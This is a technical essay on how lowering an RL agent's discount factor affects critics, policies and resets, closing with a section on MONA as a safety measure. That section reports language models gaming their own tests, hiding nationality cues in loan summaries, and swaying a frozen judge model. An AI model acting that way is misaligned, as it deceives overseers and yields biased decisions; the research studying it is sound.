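Several exploration agents have used more than one discount during training. Fedus and colleagues mention that Burda and others in 2018 used one discount for game rewards and another for an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In 2020, DeepMind's Never Give Up agent learned a family of policies, each with its own discount and weight on the bonus. The more exploratory policies had shorter horizons.

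Agent57, which followed the same year, added a rule for choosing among pairs of discount and bonus weight. It used a bandit algorithm that tried every pair from time to time and favoured those that had recently earned the highest game scores. Agent57 was the first agent to exceed the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set. MEME, a successor from 2022, reached the same benchmark with far less experience.

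When Agent57 picks a policy with a lower discount, it can keep the values it learned for the others. The network takes the choice of policy as an input, so the agent can return to a longer horizon in a later episode. The choice depends on undiscounted game scores, so the agent keeps using a short horizon only as long as this helps it score well over a whole episode. To make a short horizon last, a developer would have to fix the choice or change the score, as with the reference discount of a meta-gradient agent.

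### Short-horizon outputs on shared features

An agent meant to have a short horizon could act only on the critic's output for a discount factor of 0.9 while the output for 0.99 continues to learn. The values it acts on can be exactly right for 0.9, but if both outputs share features, the long-horizon targets still help determine what those features represent.

When a critic's outputs for different discounts share features, correcting one output can make another wrong. Suppose a critic has one shared feature, *h* = 1, and outputs 10*h* for a discount of 0.9 and 80*h* for 0.99. If the correct values are 10 and 100, the 0.9 output has no error and the 0.99 output is 20 too low. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and half the squared error as the loss, one gradient step raises *h* by 0.0001 × 80 × 20 = 0.16. This moves the 0.9 output from its correct value of 10 to 11.6. Further training can make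 both outputs correct, but the feature will have changed to suit them both.

Long horizons tend to dominate these updates because their values and errors are larger. To counter this, Sherstan and colleagues multiply the loss at each discount by 1−γ. In the example, that would cut the change in *h* to 0.0016. On Atari, scaling usually improved short-horizon predictions and worsened longer-horizon ones, though on *Centipede* it helped the longer ones most.

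Multi-Rainbow is evidence that outputs an agent never acts on can still affect its behaviour. But its unused outputs all had shorter horizons than the one it acted on, so Fedus and colleagues did not test an agent that acts on short-horizon values while also learning long-horizon ones. Such an agent's features would probably keep tracking distant rewards, which training at the low discount factor alone would do little to encourage. This wouldn't by itself make the agent pursue those rewards, because it would still choose actions using the short-horizon values.

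Outputs can also influence one another through the replay buffer. Rainbow samples transitions with large temporal-difference errors more often, and Multi-Rainbow set these sampling priorities by averaging the errors over all its outputs. The prioritized buffer lowered scores on four of the ten games tested. Preliminary runs suggested that using only the errors of the output that chose the actions worked better. In a short-horizon agent, averaging would let errors about distant rewards affect which experience trains the short-horizon values.

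### Removing the long-horizon outputs

If the critic has a separate output for each discount, deleting the output for 0.99 leaves the value at 0.9 unchanged at first. Deleting it also stops long-horizon errors from changing the shared features or setting replay priorities, but the agent can no longer be switched back by selecting the old output. In TD(Δ), deleting the last component has the same effects and also changes the critic's total, from 100 to 10 in the example.

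Deleting a critic's long-horizon outputs does not change the network's features, the policy of a separate actor, or the experience in the replay buffer. If the features still encode distant rewards, a new output trained at 0.99 might recover the old values quickly. Before the deletion, a developer can keep long-horizon errors from shaping the features by blocking the gradient from those outputs or giving them a separate network, but this would probably lose some of the benefit that Fedus and colleagues found.

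A Γ-net takes the discount factor as an input and uses the same weights to produce its values at 0.9 and 0.99, so it has no separate output for 0.99 that a developer could delete. Restricting the input to 0.9 leaves those weights in place. Training a new network to copy only the values at 0.9 would discard the old weights, but the copy could still carry over long-horizon behaviour if those values describe a policy that the agent learned at 0.99.

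## Retraining a trained critic at a lower discount

A direct experiment would train an agent at γ = 0.99, continue its training at 0.9 or 0, and measure how much of the old values remained after each stage of retraining. A brief search of preprints found no such experiment, though a wider search might. The closest match, *HJB Optimal Feedback Control with Deep Differential Value Functions and Action Constraints* (2019), changes the discount in the opposite direction. It starts a value network on a short-sighted problem and gradually makes the problem far-sighted, so that the network follows the solution it first settled on.

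None of the reset experiments below lowers the discount of a critic that keeps all its weights, so they can only suggest where old values might persist, without showing that any remain after a discount cut.

### Three ways to restart the critic

After lowering the discount, a developer can keep all the critic's weights, give its output layer new random weights, or replace the whole critic with a new one.

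In states that training still visits, a reset saves some time but isn't essential. In the constant-reward example at γ' = 0.9, a critic that keeps its old value of 100 needs 43 backups to come within 1 of the correct value of 10, while one that restarts near zero needs 22. At γ' = 0 both need one, because the target is the immediate reward.

Resetting the critic matters more for states that training no longer visits, because the old weights can keep producing wrong values there indefinitely. A new critic has no data on those states either, so its values can still be wrong, but the errors won't come from the old discount.

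The reset has to include the target network. If the target network still holds the value of 100, the new critic's first target is 91, and the excess shrinks from there just as it would have without a reset.

Replacing the output layer also leaves the earlier layers in place, and these determine which states the critic treats as similar. For example, the old critic may have learned identical features for a state with a reward of 1 now and a state with a reward of 1.106 in ten steps. At a discount of 0.9, these rewards are worth 1 and 0.39. If the features stay identical and both states are equally common in the data, any output layer that minimizes the squared error will value both at 0.69. The critic can give them different values only if its earlier layers change.

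| Procedure | What it removes at once | What can still carry old values or behaviour forward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all weights | Nothing | Old value estimates, old features, the target network, the policy |
| New output layer | The old value estimates | Old features, the policy, and the target network if the developer doesn't reset it |
| New critic | The old estimates and features | The policy, and the target network if the developer doesn't reset it |

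The developer can keep the replay buffer under all three procedures, after recomputing any stored returns, advantages or sampling priorities.

None of these procedures resets the actor. A new critic will guide the actor poorly at first, so it makes sense to train the critic alone for a while before the actor resumes learning.

### What experiments with resets have found

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms the rest of training. In their most extreme test, a soft actor-critic (SAC) agent learned to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After collecting 100 data points, the agent trained on them for 100,000 updates and then returned to its normal schedule. It had not recovered after almost a million further transitions. Penalizing large weights didn't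 help at any of the strengths they tried, from 0.00001 to 1.

Nikishin and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of the weights from that of the data. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a newly initialized agent of the same kind learned quickly when given the first agent's replay buffer. The failing agent had collected good enough data, but its networks could no longer use it.

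Their remedy is to reset part of the agent at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. They tested this on three agents and chose how much to reset separately for each:

| Agent and tasks | What they reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 layers | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | All networks | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots from camera images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 569 | 762 |

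The scores are averages over the middle half of all runs. On Atari, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Each figure comes from the best setting found for that version. The 95% intervals for SAC overlap.

The benefit depended heavily on how often the agent reused its data. The next table gives SAC's scores with one-step targets:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
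| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, the agent that kept its weights scored higher, though the intervals again overlap. So retained weights are not harmful in general. The damage came with intensive training on limited data, whereas a developer who lowers the discount late in a run usually has plenty.

The best number of layers to reset also varied. Resetting the whole network noticeably hurt SPR, perhaps because good features for Atari images take a long time to learn. For DrQ, resetting only the last layer worked slightly less well than resetting the last three. When Nikishin and colleagues reset DrQ's actor and critic separately, resetting the critic had the larger effect, but resetting everything together was the most reliable. When they also emptied the buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost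 from scratch.

In some of their DrQ runs, the critic's estimates diverged to very large numbers and failed to return to normal after hundreds of thousands of further steps. Resets solved the problem. Ordinary training can therefore leave a neural critic with values that stay far too high for a long time. But those values arose because training had become unstable. After a discount cut, a stable critic's values are too high because it learned them at the old discount, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they would also get stuck.

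Later work, such as the Atari agent BBF, has also used partial resets. BBF's discount rises again after each reset. Its experiments don't include a run that cuts the discount without a reset, which is the comparison needed here.

### When a correct critic changes nothing

Suppose that retraining works perfectly and the critic's values are all correct at the new discount. The agent may still behave exactly as before.

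Lowering the discount may leave an agent's behaviour unchanged because the old behaviour is still the best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 at once, while the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ². The right branch is better only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent trained at 0.99 should go left, and it should still go left at 0.9 and at 0. Its choice should change only if γ is lowered into that range, for example to 0.5, where the right branch is worth 12.5.

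Another reason is that actions may have equal short-horizon values. For example, suppose an agent moves through a row of 20 rooms and can go on or leave in each one. Leaving ends the episode with no reward, and going on from the last room earns a reward of 10. At any discount above 0, going on is the best action in every room. At γ' = 0, both actions are worth 0 in the first 19 rooms, because neither produces an immediate reward.

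For an actor that assigns each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the average policy-gradient update to the score of action *a* is proportional to

$$\pi(a \mid s)\left[\,Q(s,a) - V(s)\,\right]$$

When all actions tie, every Q(s, a) equals V(s), so the update is zero. If the old policy has a 99% chance of continuing in each room, it reaches the last room in 83% of episodes, and training at γ' = 0 does not lower that rate. The agent still pursues a reward 20 steps away, even though its critic is correct and its objective gives that reward no weight until the final step.

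Ties like this are common at γ' = 0 when rewards are sparse, because most actions in most states earn nothing immediately. They affect a DQN agent differently because it has no separate actor. It takes the action with the highest Q-value, so tiny errors in the network determine which of the tied actions it takes. Its behaviour may therefore change in arbitrary ways.

Practical training often adds terms that break these ties. An entropy bonus rewards the actor for choosing more randomly. A penalty for leaving the old policy, usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, does the opposite. With α as the weight on the bonus and β as the weight on the penalty, the best policy in a state is

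$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

In the first 19 rooms the exponential is the same for both actions, so only the ratio of α to β matters:

| Extra terms in the actor's objective | Chance of going on in each room | Chance of reaching the last room |
|---|---|---|
| None, or the penalty alone | 99% | 83% |
| Penalty nine times as strong as the bonus | 98.4% | 74% |
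| Equal strengths | 90.9% | 16% |
| Bonus nine times as strong as the penalty | 61.3% | 0.009% |
| Bonus alone | 50% | 0.0002% |

An entropy bonus eventually erases the old behaviour, but it can be slow. Suppose the policy stores the log-odds of continuing from each room, the learning rate is 0.1 and α is 0.01. Lowering the probability from 99% to 90% takes about 26,000 updates per room, and getting to 60% takes roughly another 10,000.

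The penalty protects the old behaviour even against small short-term rewards. The reward for leaving would have to exceed 4.6β before the agent became more likely to leave than to go on. Which behaviour the penalty protects depends on its reference policy. If a developer restarted the run after the cut and took the current policy as the new reference, the penalty would protect the long-horizon policy. A reference from before the long-horizon training would pull the agent away from that policy.

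At γ' = 0, the actor is more likely than the critic to preserve long-horizon behaviour, because the critic's estimates no longer enter any target and don't bias the actor's updates when used as a baseline.

### The discount's two places in an actor-critic agent

A discount factor appears in two places in the theory of actor-critic methods. Zhang and colleagues write γ_c for the discount in the critic's target and γ_a for a weight on the actor's updates. For a single episode, the actor's update is

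$$\sum_t \gamma_a^{\,t}\; A_{\gamma_c}(s_t, a_t)\; \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where A is the advantage of the chosen action. The theory says that both should equal the γ in the objective. The weight γ_a^t appears because the objective counts discounted reward from the start of the episode, so choices made late in the episode matter less. In practice, most implementations leave it out, which amounts to setting γ_a = 1.

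Zhang and colleagues compared PPO with and without the weight on 12 combinations of a simulated robot and a discount factor. Standard PPO, which omits the weight, did better on eight, even though they scored both versions on discounted return. They then tested a third version that kept the weight but added a second policy output. This output learned from the late steps without controlling the robot, so it could help only by improving the shared features. The third version did better than the weighted one on all eight and roughly matched standard PPO on five of them.

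The result reversed when late rewards were misleading. Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of the reward once γ^t had fallen below 0.05, late enough that the change had little effect on the discounted return. Standard PPO then did much worse than both other versions in 10 of the 12 tasks.

The weight strongly affects how the actor responds to a lower discount. At step 50 of an episode, it is 0.61 for a discount of 0.99 and 0.005 for 0.9. At γ' = 0, it is zero for every step after the first. A developer who follows the theory and lowers both discounts would almost stop training the actor in states late in an episode, so the old policy would remain there. This is acceptable under that objective because late rewards hardly count.

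A developer who wants the agent to have a short horizon at every step should lower γ_c and leave γ_a at 1. The advantage must also use the new discount. Lowering only γ_a would leave the critic's long-horizon values in place, and the agent would keep choosing actions to get distant reward.

### A test for leftover values

The most useful comparison is between the retrained critic and a new critic trained at the lower discount on the same policy. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) has a notation that makes the common target explicit:

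$$V_{\gamma_2}^{\pi_{\gamma_1}}(s)$$

is the value, at discount γ_2, of a policy that the agent learned at γ_1. Here both critics should learn the value at 0.9 of the policy learned at 0.99. Comparing the retrained critic with the best short-horizon policy's values would mix up errors in the critic with changes the policy has yet to make.

A full test could proceed as follows:

1. Train an agent at 0.99 and freeze its policy. Choose some states that this training covered and withhold them from all later training. A second starting area that the agent never enters from elsewhere would work well, since bootstrapping then can't carry errors out of it.
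2. Continue at 0.9 with three critics, one for each restart procedure, on identical data. Add a control critic that keeps all its weights but whose earlier training, on the same data and for the same number of updates, was already at 0.9.
3. At regular intervals, run the frozen policy from visited and withheld states and compare each critic's estimates with the returns, discounted at 0.9.
4. Repeat the experiment with a different distant reward in the original training and everything else the same, including the policy and the random seeds.
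5. Unfreeze the policy and check whether its choices change as training continues.

The fourth step gives the cleanest measurement. Suppose a state lies 100 steps before a reward, which is 10 in one version of the original training and 20 in the other. At a discount of 0.99, the two critics' values for that state differ by 3.66. After the discount is cut, both critics train on the same data with the same reward, so the correct difference is zero. Any remaining difference comes from the old training, whether or not the critics are otherwise accurate.

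Exact backups give a reference for how fast this trace should fade. If the reward sizes stay different after the cut, the difference after *k* backups would be 10 × 0.9^k × 0.99^(100−k), or about 1.41 after ten and 0.03 after fifty. If both versions have the same reward, the difference reaches exactly zero at the hundredth backup, when the real reward enters the estimate.

Step 3 needs several runs, because two new critics with different random initial weights will also disagree, especially in withheld states. Zhang and colleagues found signs that this problem is worse at high discounts. They gave PPO's critic extra next states to bootstrap from, most of which it had not trained on. This was mostly harmless at a discount of 0.99, but at a discount of 1 it significantly lowered performance in four of six tasks.

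Each result would point to a different cause:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The critic that kept its weights starts too high in visited states, then matches the new critic | The old values decay with ordinary training |
| It remains worse than the new critic in visited states, and so does the control | Long training has damaged the network, whatever the discount |
| It remains worse in visited states, but the control does not | Something specific to the old discount persists, such as its features or a stale target |
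| The trace of the old distant reward persists only in withheld states | Training never reaches the weights that hold it |
| The critic with a new output layer differs consistently from the entirely new one | The retained layers still have an effect |
| All the critics have the same error | The data or the type of network is at fault, and the old discount is not |
| The critics are accurate, but the agent still pursues the distant reward | The policy preserves the behaviour, or it is still the best choice |

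To separate the two explanations in the last row, the test should include choices where the best action differs between the discounts by a clear margin, such as a reward of 1 now against a reward of 2 in ten steps. In that example, an agent that waits at a discount of 0.9 is making an error. States where the actions tie should form a separate group, because old behaviour there is not evidence about the critic.

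A visible cue can show whether the policy still responds to distant reward. For example, a sign at the start of a corridor could display the size of the reward at the end. If changing the displayed size changes the agent's choice, even though the reward lies far beyond the new horizon, the policy has kept a dependence it learned at the old discount. Repeating the check with a newly initialized actor would show whether the critic helps maintain that dependence.

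The same test at γ' = 0 should give much simpler results for the critic. In visited states, it only has to predict the next reward, so any lasting error there would point to a problem with the network or the learning rate. Errors in withheld states can't spread. The policy's behavior would be more interesting.

### Short horizons as a safety measure

In AI safety, the main reason to shorten an agent's horizon is to prevent reward hacking that depends on several steps working together. MONA, which adds an overseer's approval to each action's immediate reward, uses a short horizon from the start of training.

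Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, which let poor code score well. With MONA, the code scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones. Both methods gave each step the same reward, but only ordinary training passed the reward for the code back to the test-writing step.

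In another setting, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve them. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the model to hide clues about nationality in its wording. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinarily trained model's accuracy fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

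At γ' = 0 with γ_a = 1, retraining uses MONA's rule without the approval, because no later reward affects the update for an earlier action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. The proof covers only the incentives the objective creates, and they state that it doesn't guarantee anything about the policy, which might carry out multi-step hacks for other reasons.

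That caveat is much more serious for a retrained agent. Farquhar and colleagues consider it unlikely that a short-horizon agent would find a long reward hack by chance. An agent previously trained on a long horizon may already have learned one, and where the short-horizon values tie, nothing in the new objective removes it.

A discount of 0.9 also gives some weight to rewards that a strict limit on the horizon would exclude. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA with such a limit, which counts rewards for a set number of steps and ignores everything after that except through approval. At a discount of 0.9, 35% of the total weight falls beyond the effective horizon of ten steps. A reward of 1,000 that is 50 steps away is still worth about 5, which could outweigh any nearby reward.

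Old values can also undermine a strict limit on the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues limited the horizon in their gridworld by running value iteration for a set number of backups. This works if the values start at zero. In the constant-reward example, ten backups at 0.9 from zero give 6.5, which is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards. Ten backups from the old critic's 100 give 41.4, of which 34.9 comes from the old estimate.

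The other big difference is the overseer's approval. It gives the agent a reason to prefer one action over another when the immediate reward is the same for both, so it can break the ties that preserve old behaviour. In the row of rooms, an overseer who disapproved of going on could make leaving the better choice in the first room, if the difference in approval outweighed any penalty for changing the policy.

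Approval can also restore the old objective. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy for the full long-horizon task if the approval for each action equals the value of the next state under the best long-horizon policy. The old critic would be a convenient source of approval for a retrained agent because it already estimates how useful each state is. If those estimates were accurate, an agent trained at γ' = 0 with them, multiplied by the old γ, as approval would relearn the long-horizon policy.

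Using the old policy as a judge carries a similar risk. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen model completed the decision. The agent learned to influence that model through the tone of its summaries, and it began using nationality again. They recommend basing approval on the overseer's prediction of whether an action will help, not on the actual outcome. It is still unclear how much approval can safely depend on outcomes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies this question in an extended version of the gridworld.
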